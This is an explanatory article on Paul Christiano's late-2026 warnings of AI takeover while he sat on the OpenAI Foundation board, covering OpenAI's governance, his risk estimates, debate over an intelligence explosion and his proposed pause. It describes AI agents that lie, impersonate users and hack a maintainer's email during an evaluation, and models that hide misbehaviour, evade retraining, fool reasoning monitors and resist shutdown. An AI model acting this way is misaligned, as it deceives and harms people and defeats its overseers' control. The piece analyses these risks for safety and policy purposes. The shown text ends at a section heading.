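# Paul Christiano's AI takeover warnings as an OpenAI Foundation board member, November 2026

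## Paul Christiano and OpenAI's two boards

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Two months later, while still a director, he said publicly that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people could not stop them.

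Other researchers have made similar forecasts, but few help govern a company that builds the AI systems they warn about. It is easy to misjudge how much authority Christiano has, because OpenAI has two boards with mostly the same members and he can vote on only one.

### Career

Christiano has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research. His best-known work from those years is on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The first model then trains to produce answers the second scores highly. According to METR's short biography, *Paul Christiano*, he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early paper on the method, published in 2017.

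After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to align AI systems more advanced than today's. METR, which tests what AI models can do, began as an ARC project and later became independent. He once sat on METR's board but no longer has any tie to it.

He joined the government in 2024 as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His official biography, NIST's *Paul Christiano*, describes the job as designing and running tests of frontier models, the most capable ones, focusing on abilities that matter for national security. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he stayed on as a senior technical advisor.

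In August 2026 he went back to ARC as executive director. He wrote in *Returning to ARC* that its research would be his main focus for the next six months, with some time left for advising governments and AI developers. About five weeks later he also took on the OpenAI directorship, which is part-time.

### How people could lose control

The same August post briefly explains how Christiano thinks AI could escape human control. Developers train models by rewarding success at tasks. Models sometimes find ways to cheat, and developers penalize the cheating they catch. A model trained this way may still seek reward and only try harder to avoid the penalty. If developers discover such a model misbehaving, they will take back control and retrain it, so the model has an incentive to hide its misbehavior and to keep them from taking back control. Christiano thinks that very powerful and widely deployed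 systems could probably do this permanently.

He worries more that training could nudge a capable model toward some ambitious long-term goal. Today's models focus on the task in front of them and would attempt a takeover only if it helped with that task. A model with a long-term goal would try to get deployed as widely as possible, and since models can already tell when someone is testing them, it would behave well in every test. Further training would then reinforce the new goal, because the model would look better aligned than its predecessor.

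In September, Christiano called the danger loss of control, the point after which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. He expects developers to reach that point if they build superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) before alignment methods improve substantially.

ARC's research is his attempt at a backup plan. ARC aims to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it will do in situations its training did not cover. In August he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

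### The September appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026. He became a director of the Foundation and a member of its board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI and can hold back a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was running Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Christiano also attends board meetings of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models, as a non-voting observer.

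Christiano is a director of OpenAI's nonprofit only. He observes the company's board but does not vote on its business. Some coverage got this wrong, including Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, which says he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit.

Bret Taylor chairs both boards. He was co-chief executive of Salesforce and now runs the AI startup Sierra, according to Inside Philanthropy. In the announcement, Taylor praised Christiano's work as "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions posed by increasingly capable systems" and said that his technical judgment and government experience would strengthen oversight. The Foundation called Christiano "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". It gave as a reason for choosing him that its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, so it probably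 expected him to keep voicing doubts, as he has done.

Christiano had voiced his warnings on the day he joined. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He did not want anyone to take his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked the public to judge every AI developer by behavior that outsiders can verify. Some AI safety researchers objected to the move anyway.

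Christiano kept his government post, with a restriction. In a one-sentence footnote to the announcement, the Foundation wrote that, as a senior technical advisor, he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. The restriction applies only to his government work. Barring him from OpenAI matters keeps a director of OpenAI's parent from shaping how the government treats OpenAI. The bar on model evaluations is broader, with good reason, since someone with a seat at OpenAI should not be grading its competitors' models or seeing the confidential results. It must also have taken away much of his old job, which centered on evaluating frontier models. The Foundation did not say in the footnote who at the government center enforces the recusal.

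### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes, and OpenAI completed a different plan on October 28, 2025. This plan is called the recapitalization because it replaced the old ownership claims with ordinary shares. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that also has a duty to pursue a stated public mission. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

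The Foundation held 26% of the company at the closing, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Any new shares issued since the closing could have reduced the 26% stake.

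The Foundation holds only 26% of the company but controls it through a separate class of stock, Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting. Under it, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, and can remove them too. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or give other stock a vote in electing directors.

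Shareholders other than the Foundation can also take part in removing directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates critical of the restructuring, points to a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The vote is hard to win while the Foundation keeps its 26% stake. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote in favor.

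A more serious limit is that most of the Foundation directors, who have the power to hire and fire the company's directors, also sit on the company's board, so to replace that board they would have to replace themselves. Not For Private Gain argued that if those directors end up loyal mainly to the company, this power becomes effectively meaningless. OpenAI defends the overlap by saying that it avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together.

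The agreements with the attorneys general address part of this conflict. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties in each role. The conflict remains on other issues, where the company's directors can also weigh stockholders' interests. Christiano does not face this conflict because he owes his duties as a director to the Foundation, its mission and the public it serves.

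### Who sits on the boards

In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors: Taylor, Kolter, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

The OpenAI Foundation then added two bankers to both boards: David Vélez, founder and chief executive of Nubank, Latin America's largest digital bank, and Robin Vince, chairman and chief executive of the American financial company BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported the appointments in July and connected them with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that both men may have a conflict of interest, because their companies are OpenAI customers significant enough to be profiled on its website.

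The Foundation's board has eleven members, including Christiano, assuming nobody has left since June. Nine of them, all but Kolter and Christiano, are also directors of the company. As of late November, OpenAI Foundation's *Nyheder*, the Danish version of its news page, listed no board appointment after Christiano's, but it might not list resignations. If the count is right, Christiano has one vote in eleven on who directs the company, and he and Kolter cannot pass a decision that the other nine oppose.

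The two observers may not have the same access. California's memorandum entitles the committee's chair, Kolter, to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He is also entitled to all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security. The memorandum has no equivalent guarantee for ordinary committee members, and the Foundation's announcement gave no details of what Christiano may attend or read.

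His arrival also bears on OpenAI's promise to both attorneys general that, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. Ten months into that year, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had yet to designate one. Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline.

Whether he fulfills the promise depends on which state's wording one uses. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls only for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano satisfies that. The California Attorney General asked for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, NFP being the nonprofit. He satisfies that too if "current" means a director when the deadline arrives, but not if it means someone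 who was already a director in October 2025. On that stricter reading, one of those earlier directors should have given up a seat on the company's board, and eight people would now sit on both boards instead of nine. OpenAI's description of the plan fits the stricter reading better, since in it a second Foundation director "will also transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it referred broadly to its commitments to the attorneys general but did not link his seat to this one.

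## His risk estimates from September to November 2026

Christiano estimated the danger three times that autumn: in the statement he published on joining the board, in a lecture in Toronto on November 9, and on a podcast a week later. His estimates range from 4% to about 50%, mostly because he was estimating different things. They cover either one year or three, and some assume that AI companies build as fast as they can, while others allow for the chance that companies or governments slow things down.

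### The September argument

Christiano's September statement starts from the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do everything that AI researchers do, each improvement in training methods gives a company more and better researchers to look for the next one. Two things work against this loop. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and testing ideas takes computing power, which does not grow just because there are more researchers. Christiano called the existing evidence very uncertain but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome both. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research.

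He said the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. That would be about nine years of progress in six months, or roughly eighteen times as fast. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

Christiano wrote that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days earlier, was more guarded. In it, the company said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it described a system that works under human supervision. That is more a target than a forecast, and OpenAI could hit it and still be some way from full automation, because a supervised researcher might still need people to choose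 what to work on. Christiano's own forecast was much vaguer, from several months to several years, so his argument does not depend on OpenAI's date.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. The company said it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

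Companies train these agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for success. In August, Christiano explained why this might teach a model to cheat and hide it, and in September he added that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

He later gave another example, which Field (2026) reported from Toronto in *'Sock puppets'*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating Anthropic's Claude on a challenge. To complete it, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. When a maintainer of the software blocked it, the agent lied, posed as another user to vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. The agent was still working on the institute's challenge,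 so this is better evidence of cheating and concealment than of the long-term ambitions that worry Christiano more.

An intelligence explosion would make such misbehavior more dangerous. Alignment would become technically harder because the systems would be smarter and stranger, and the consequences of failure would quickly become more severe. Christiano wrote that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, most of them could die.

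He pointed to *An Alien Mind*, an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist accepted much of this (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki strongly expected that AI could keep improving at its recent pace until it drives its own development. Pachocki also explained that monitoring gets harder as models improve, because OpenAI mainly relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki gave no probability of disaster but concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

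In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 15% over three years and 4% in the first year. He called these figures "all-things-considered", meaning that they allow for everything that might happen, including slowdowns and new laws. He also warned against reading too much into them, since they expressed his subjective beliefs and showed roughly how big he thought the problem was. He did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

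His two estimates together imply that he expected the danger to grow. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over three, then someone who gets through the first year safely faces about 11.5% over the next two, or nearly 6% a year.

### The Toronto lectures

In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks. Press reports give different dates for when he spoke. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) dates the opening lecture to a Tuesday. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Tuesday in the subheading but Monday in the article. A photo caption in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) dates his talk to October.

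The remarks about a three-year risk date from Monday, November 9, because they opened the first Hinton Lecture. The organizer's program, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, lists one lecture a night from that Monday to Wednesday, November 11, each with a recording. The first was on alignment, the second on staying in control of AI that improves itself, and the third on governance.

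Christiano started with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Anyone who then tried to stop the AI systems, he said, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Wells, he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if people could not keep the environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would be a sort of end to human self-determination.

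He found it hard to say how high the risk was. He called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as rapidly as possible. He hoped governments would lower the risk by sharply slowing development, but he thought it would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

He also saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months, although he thought much of the risk would come later. He said the events of the previous three to six months had alarmed people who followed the field closely and were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

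In Tuesday's lecture he explained why governments might fail to stop an AI system that resisted them. The system could recruit human allies, play people with conflicting goals against each other and create confusion about what was going on, Gibbs reported. A government trying to shut it down would have to act while the public could not tell whether AI was the problem, or whether the government or technology companies were abusing it. A shutdown on this scale needs public cooperation as well as a technical way to switch the system off.

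### The podcast of November 16

A week after the first lecture, Christiano gave an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, published as Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*. Asked how likely a takeover was, he said the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them significantly.

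He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the industry did not slow down. He said people would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them. His main short-term worry was the increasing automation of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or 12 months away.

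The chance of takeover is lower than the one-in-three chance of superintelligence, because people might keep control of a superintelligence. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If people lost control in half the cases where superintelligence was built, the risk at full speed would be about 17% over the year, rising to 30% if they lost control in nine cases out of ten. Both figures are consistent with Christiano's estimate of "significantly more than 10%".

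### Conditional and overall estimates

The table separates conditional estimates, which hold only if something else happens, from all-things-considered ones. Christiano used the term "all-things-considered" only in September. The table classifies his November estimates from context, because each time he went on to say what would happen if development continued at full speed.

| Date | Event | Period | Estimate | Type |
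|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Loss of control | 1 year | 4% | All-things-considered |
| September 9 | Loss of control | 3 years | 15% | All-things-considered |
| November 9 | AI takeover | 3 years | "High risk" | All-things-considered |
| November 9 | AI takeover | 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" | Conditional on the fastest possible development |
| November 9 | AI takeover | 6–12 months | "Meaningful risk" | All-things-considered |
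| November 16 | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | All-things-considered |
| November 16 | AI takeover | 1 year | "Significantly more than" 10% | Conditional on full speed |
| November 16 | Superintelligence | 1 year | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" | Conditional on no slowdown |

A coin flip sounds far worse than 15%, but the same person can believe both. Suppose, as an illustration, that the three-year risk is 50% if companies build at full speed and 5% if they do not. If there is a 22% chance of full speed, the overall risk is

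0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%.

The 50% comes from Christiano, and the other inputs are made up. The example shows that the coin flip does not by itself mean he had raised his September estimate.

His other remarks in Toronto make it harder to keep the total at 15%. He said the risk would be "exceptionally high" even if governments hit the brakes, and 5% may be too low for that. If that risk is 10%, the chance of full speed has to fall to one in eight for the total to stay at 15%. If it is above 15%, the total exceeds 15% however unlikely full speed is. A 50% chance of full speed, with a 10% risk otherwise, gives a total of 30%. He gave no new three-year number, but his estimate may well have risen above 15% by November, depending on what he counts as "exceptionally high" and how much faster than today "as rapidly as possible" would be.

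It is similarly unclear whether Christiano's podcast remark, "more like 10% than 1%," means that his one-year estimate had risen from September's 4%. In percentage points it would be an increase, because 4% is three points from 1% and six from 10%. But people who compare risks of such different sizes usually think in ratios, and in that case he could have described the September estimate in the same words, since 4% is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

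The podcast remark alone therefore does not prove that he raised his estimate, but other things he said on the podcast suggest that he did. He said the situation had been on his mind especially over the last few weeks, and he spoke of a move from a hypothetical future risk to a "pretty severe" one within 6–12 months. If he did raise the one-year risk to 10% and left the later years unchanged, his three-year estimate would rise from 15% to about 20%, which is noticeable but much smaller than a rise from 15% to 50%.

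### "The most likely reason they will die"

Christiano's starkest claim in the first lecture was that, for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". The claim did not include a number. For comparison, cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada and heart disease a little under a fifth, according to recent Statistics Canada figures.

For AI to be the most likely cause of death, it has to kill more of the audience than cancer does. If AI kills some share of the audience and the rest die of the usual causes in the usual proportions, cancer kills a quarter of the rest. AI is then the most likely cause if it kills more than 20% of the audience. At exactly 20%, cancer would kill a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20% of the audience.

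The chance that a given person dies this way is roughly the chance of a takeover in their lifetime multiplied by the chance that a takeover kills them. The table shows the result for several values, which are Christiano's own only where they happen to match the figures above.

| Chance of takeover | If it kills 30% of people | If it kills 50% | If it kills 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 13.5% |
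| 30% | 9% | 15% | 27% |
| 50% | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| 70% | 21% | 35% | 63% |

If the risk of a takeover is 15%, Christiano's September estimate for three years, his claim is false even if a takeover kills everyone. At 50%, it is true if a takeover kills more than two people in five. But most of the audience will live much longer than three years, so the relevant risk is the one over their lifetimes, which Christiano did not give. He also said only that many deaths were reasonably likely, and "many" could mean far fewer than two in five. His claim is true only if the lifetime risk is well above 15% and a takeover would kill a large part of humanity. He may believe both, but his published figures do not establish either.

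How one groups the causes of death also matters a little. If each type of cancer counted separately, heart disease would lead, and AI would need to kill only about 15% of the audience to surpass it. Deaths from AI accidents short of a takeover would also strengthen his case.

The claim is much easier to defend if it covers only the next three years. A 40-year-old Canadian has well under a 1% chance of dying in that time. If there is a 15% chance of a takeover in the same period, and even a one-in-ten chance that it kills them within the period, that adds a 1.5% risk of death. On his September figures, AI could easily be the most likely reason for a 40-year-old to die in the next three years. People in their seventies and eighties have an ordinary risk many times higher, so the takeover would have to be deadlier for the claim to hold for them.

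### AI mathematics and faster research

Christiano attributed his growing concern in November mainly to hundreds of mathematics results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding by METR, the evaluation group that began at ARC (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The mathematics is strong evidence that AI systems can do original intellectual work. It is weaker evidence of how soon they will automate AI research. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, which makes mathematics well suited to training by reward. Pachocki wrote that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. But he also wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, and had chosen to put automated research first. So some of the mathematical ability is probably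 a by-product of more general progress, which supports Christiano's reading.

METR's finding bears more directly on his argument because it concerns AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out four days before the first lecture. METR staff had spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though figures of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

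Much of the public evidence comes from one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's report, says that scores on this index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, METR got only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

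METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Christiano's argument depends on this, because a company that progresses faster only by buying more chips has no feedback loop. Outsiders cannot check the guess, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers speed up. METR's conclusion deserves weight because its staff saw the full evidence and were free to disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

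If the finding is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts.

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training algorithms use that power. If each normally supplies half of the growth in capabilities, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double total growth while computing power grows at its old rate. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

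Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labor:

research output ∝ √(labor × computing power).

With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff had informally estimated a twelvefold speed-up from their internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a different balance between labor and computing power would change the answer a lot.

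Cotra also said the gains could compound, as better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. Simply extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. Christiano gave a similar conditional forecast ten days later, though he put the chance at only one in three. A twofold speed-up is far smaller than the eighteenfold one his September statement implied, and the disagreement is largely about whether the first would lead to the second.

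More evidence of rapid progress came after the podcast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for METR, tested public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. It found that these skills were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Few of the critics dispute that AI is speeding up AI research, but they doubt that the speed-up will be self-reinforcing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

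Some economists have argued that extra research labor achieves little unless computing power grows with it. Davidson thought METR had ruled out the strongest form of this view, because more labor had already doubled Anthropic's pace. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover them without more chips. As Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported seeing no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, Davidson thought full automation would make it two to three times as fast, which he believed the world could not handle.

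Ramez Naam's objection concerns automation itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. He compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need to do it. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Work inside a company is messier than a test, with vaguer goals and fewer ways to check an answer.

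This seriously weakens the case for expecting full automation within months because models do well on long test tasks. It matters less for METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns how fast the models improved rather than how long the agents worked unaided. OpenAI's own data suggests that researchers can get much more done even with agents that need frequent correction. But such agents still depend on people, and the kind of explosion Christiano described begins only when people are no longer needed.

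In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered a related objection. Cindy Wu had argued on X that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since an AI system will find ways to score well on a bad measure without improving. Patel replied that AI research already has plenty of good measures. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods that succeed on one measure also tend to work elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

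Patel's reply is more convincing about capabilities than about safety. A company can measure whether a new model predicts text better, but it has no comparable test of whether the model would behave well once it was powerful enough to resist correction. If Patel is right, AI systems could automate the easily measured part of the research while alignment falls behind, which is roughly what Christiano fears.

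*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) later brought together two people with sharply different forecasts. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Those figures come from Patel's introduction. In the conversation, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, a lower number for a slightly longer period.

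Erdil's reason is the one Davidson raised, that an explosion requires AI systems to keep finding large improvements through many rounds with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence that they can, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Once that happens, he expects present weaknesses, such as AI needing far more data than people need, to disappear fairly quickly.

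Erdil's and Christiano's estimates are closer than they look. If people lost control in half of all intelligence explosions, Erdil's 10–20% would imply a 5–10% risk of takeover over three years, against Christiano's 15% in September. Erdil might well choose a figure lower than half, since he and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, but he would have to choose about one in twenty to get the risk under 1%. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their own probabilities were not hugely different, and that in either case the world needed a plan it did not have.

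## His call for labs to stop improving training algorithms

Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI developers should stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. He spoke as a private citizen, but OpenAI is one of the developers he meant. His proposal goes further than the slowdown OpenAI's chief executive has backed.

### What would stop and what would continue

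Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. According to Constantin, Christiano said labs should not keep improving either stage with their current security: "I think they should stop that right now." He said such improvements spread freely even in normal times and a thief could take them quickly.

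He was talking about training methods, such as a way to learn more from the same data. A thief who steals a method can use it to train new models and keep improving them, whereas stealing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, yields only that model. According to Patel's summary, only algorithmic progress would stop, but labs would have to secure both their weights and their research secrets before resuming it.

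Taken literally, the proposal would let a lab continue most of its work. OpenAI could keep selling its models, buying chips and working on alignment and security. It could even train larger models, as long as it used its existing methods. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) also describes the proposal as a pause on certain kinds of algorithmic progress.

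Stopping this work would still slow AI down a lot. On Cotra's assumptions, better algorithms now account for three-quarters of the growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models. Without further improvements, progress would fall to a quarter of the present pace, or half the old pace. The effect would take a while to appear, because labs have recent discoveries they haven't yet used in a large training run.

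Mowshowitz gives a broader version, in which labs pause until both their security and their alignment are ready. The difference matters because security might take a year and alignment could take much longer. Patel, Constantin and Häggström mention only security as the condition for resuming, and Christiano's reasoning is about theft, so he probably meant the narrower version.

### Why security would have to come first

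Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. Training methods leak easily. They spread among researchers even without spying, and someone inside a lab's systems can copy them quickly.
2. A rival that gets the methods, or the models themselves, no longer has to catch up by its own efforts.
3. Labs will probably need to slow down during an intelligence explosion, since Christiano thinks it quite likely that they would at some point become unable to control their systems.
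4. If a rival has the same methods by then, it can race ahead as soon as the lab slows down. The lab may therefore keep going even when it can see that its models are dangerous.

Labs should therefore secure their methods before they develop ones more worth stealing. In his summary, Patel names China as the likely thief, and Christiano said the present arrangement was bad for US national security. People who oppose slowing down often say China would catch up. Christiano answers that China could catch up anyway by theft, and at the worst possible moment. This argument gives people who care about American power a reason to support a pause even if they doubt that AI will take over.

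Better security might also help against the AI systems themselves. In the takeover scenario that Häggström takes from the podcast, a swarm of a company's own agents gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Measures that make weights hard to steal would also make this copying harder, although an agent already working inside the company starts with more access than an outside thief.

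A lab could in principle improve its security and its algorithms at the same time, but Christiano estimated that the security work would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. If it took a full year and the lab kept improving its algorithms, his forecast implies about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive before the work was done.

The worry about theft is older than this proposal. In "Lock Down the Labs," a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of national defense projects. He thought they could barely keep out amateurs using ready-made hacking tools, let alone China's Ministry of State Security.

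Christiano's timetable of six to 12 months may be enough for labs to secure themselves against amateurs, but his argument is mainly about theft by states, which can bribe employees, plant agents and spend years on a single target. If labs had to be safe from states before resuming, the pause could last much longer than a year. His estimate is more plausible if labs only had to become much harder to rob than they are today, but some risk of theft would remain.

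### The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In Constantin's account, they reached Slack, a workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the algorithmic work. Patel cited researchers who had reached OpenAI's internal code.

Anthropic has described a less serious intrusion. In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said it had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The company said the intruders did not get model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the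 risk. This is probably the Anthropic case Christiano had in mind, because it also involved internal messages.

Both accounts could be true. Researchers discuss their methods in messages, so someone who read enough of them might learn how a lab trains its models without seeing any code. But having enough access to take the methods is different from taking them, and Cathedral was testing Anthropic's defenses. The intrusions are good evidence that a competent spy agency could get in, since less capable people did, but weak evidence that one already has.

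OpenAI had done a lot of security work over the summer, but mainly to contain AI agents rather than to prevent theft. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes what the company had changed since its agents hacked Hugging Face. It put stronger barriers around code that models write, cut more of its research systems off from the internet, and reduced the standing access that accounts have. Reducing access also makes theft harder, but a barrier around an agent does not stop a spy who has an employee's password.

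OpenAI said this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That supports Christiano's view that proper security takes months. It also means a lab that is serious about security will slow down somewhat even if it never agrees to a pause, so a pause would set it back less than it seems.

### Whether a pause by two labs would hold

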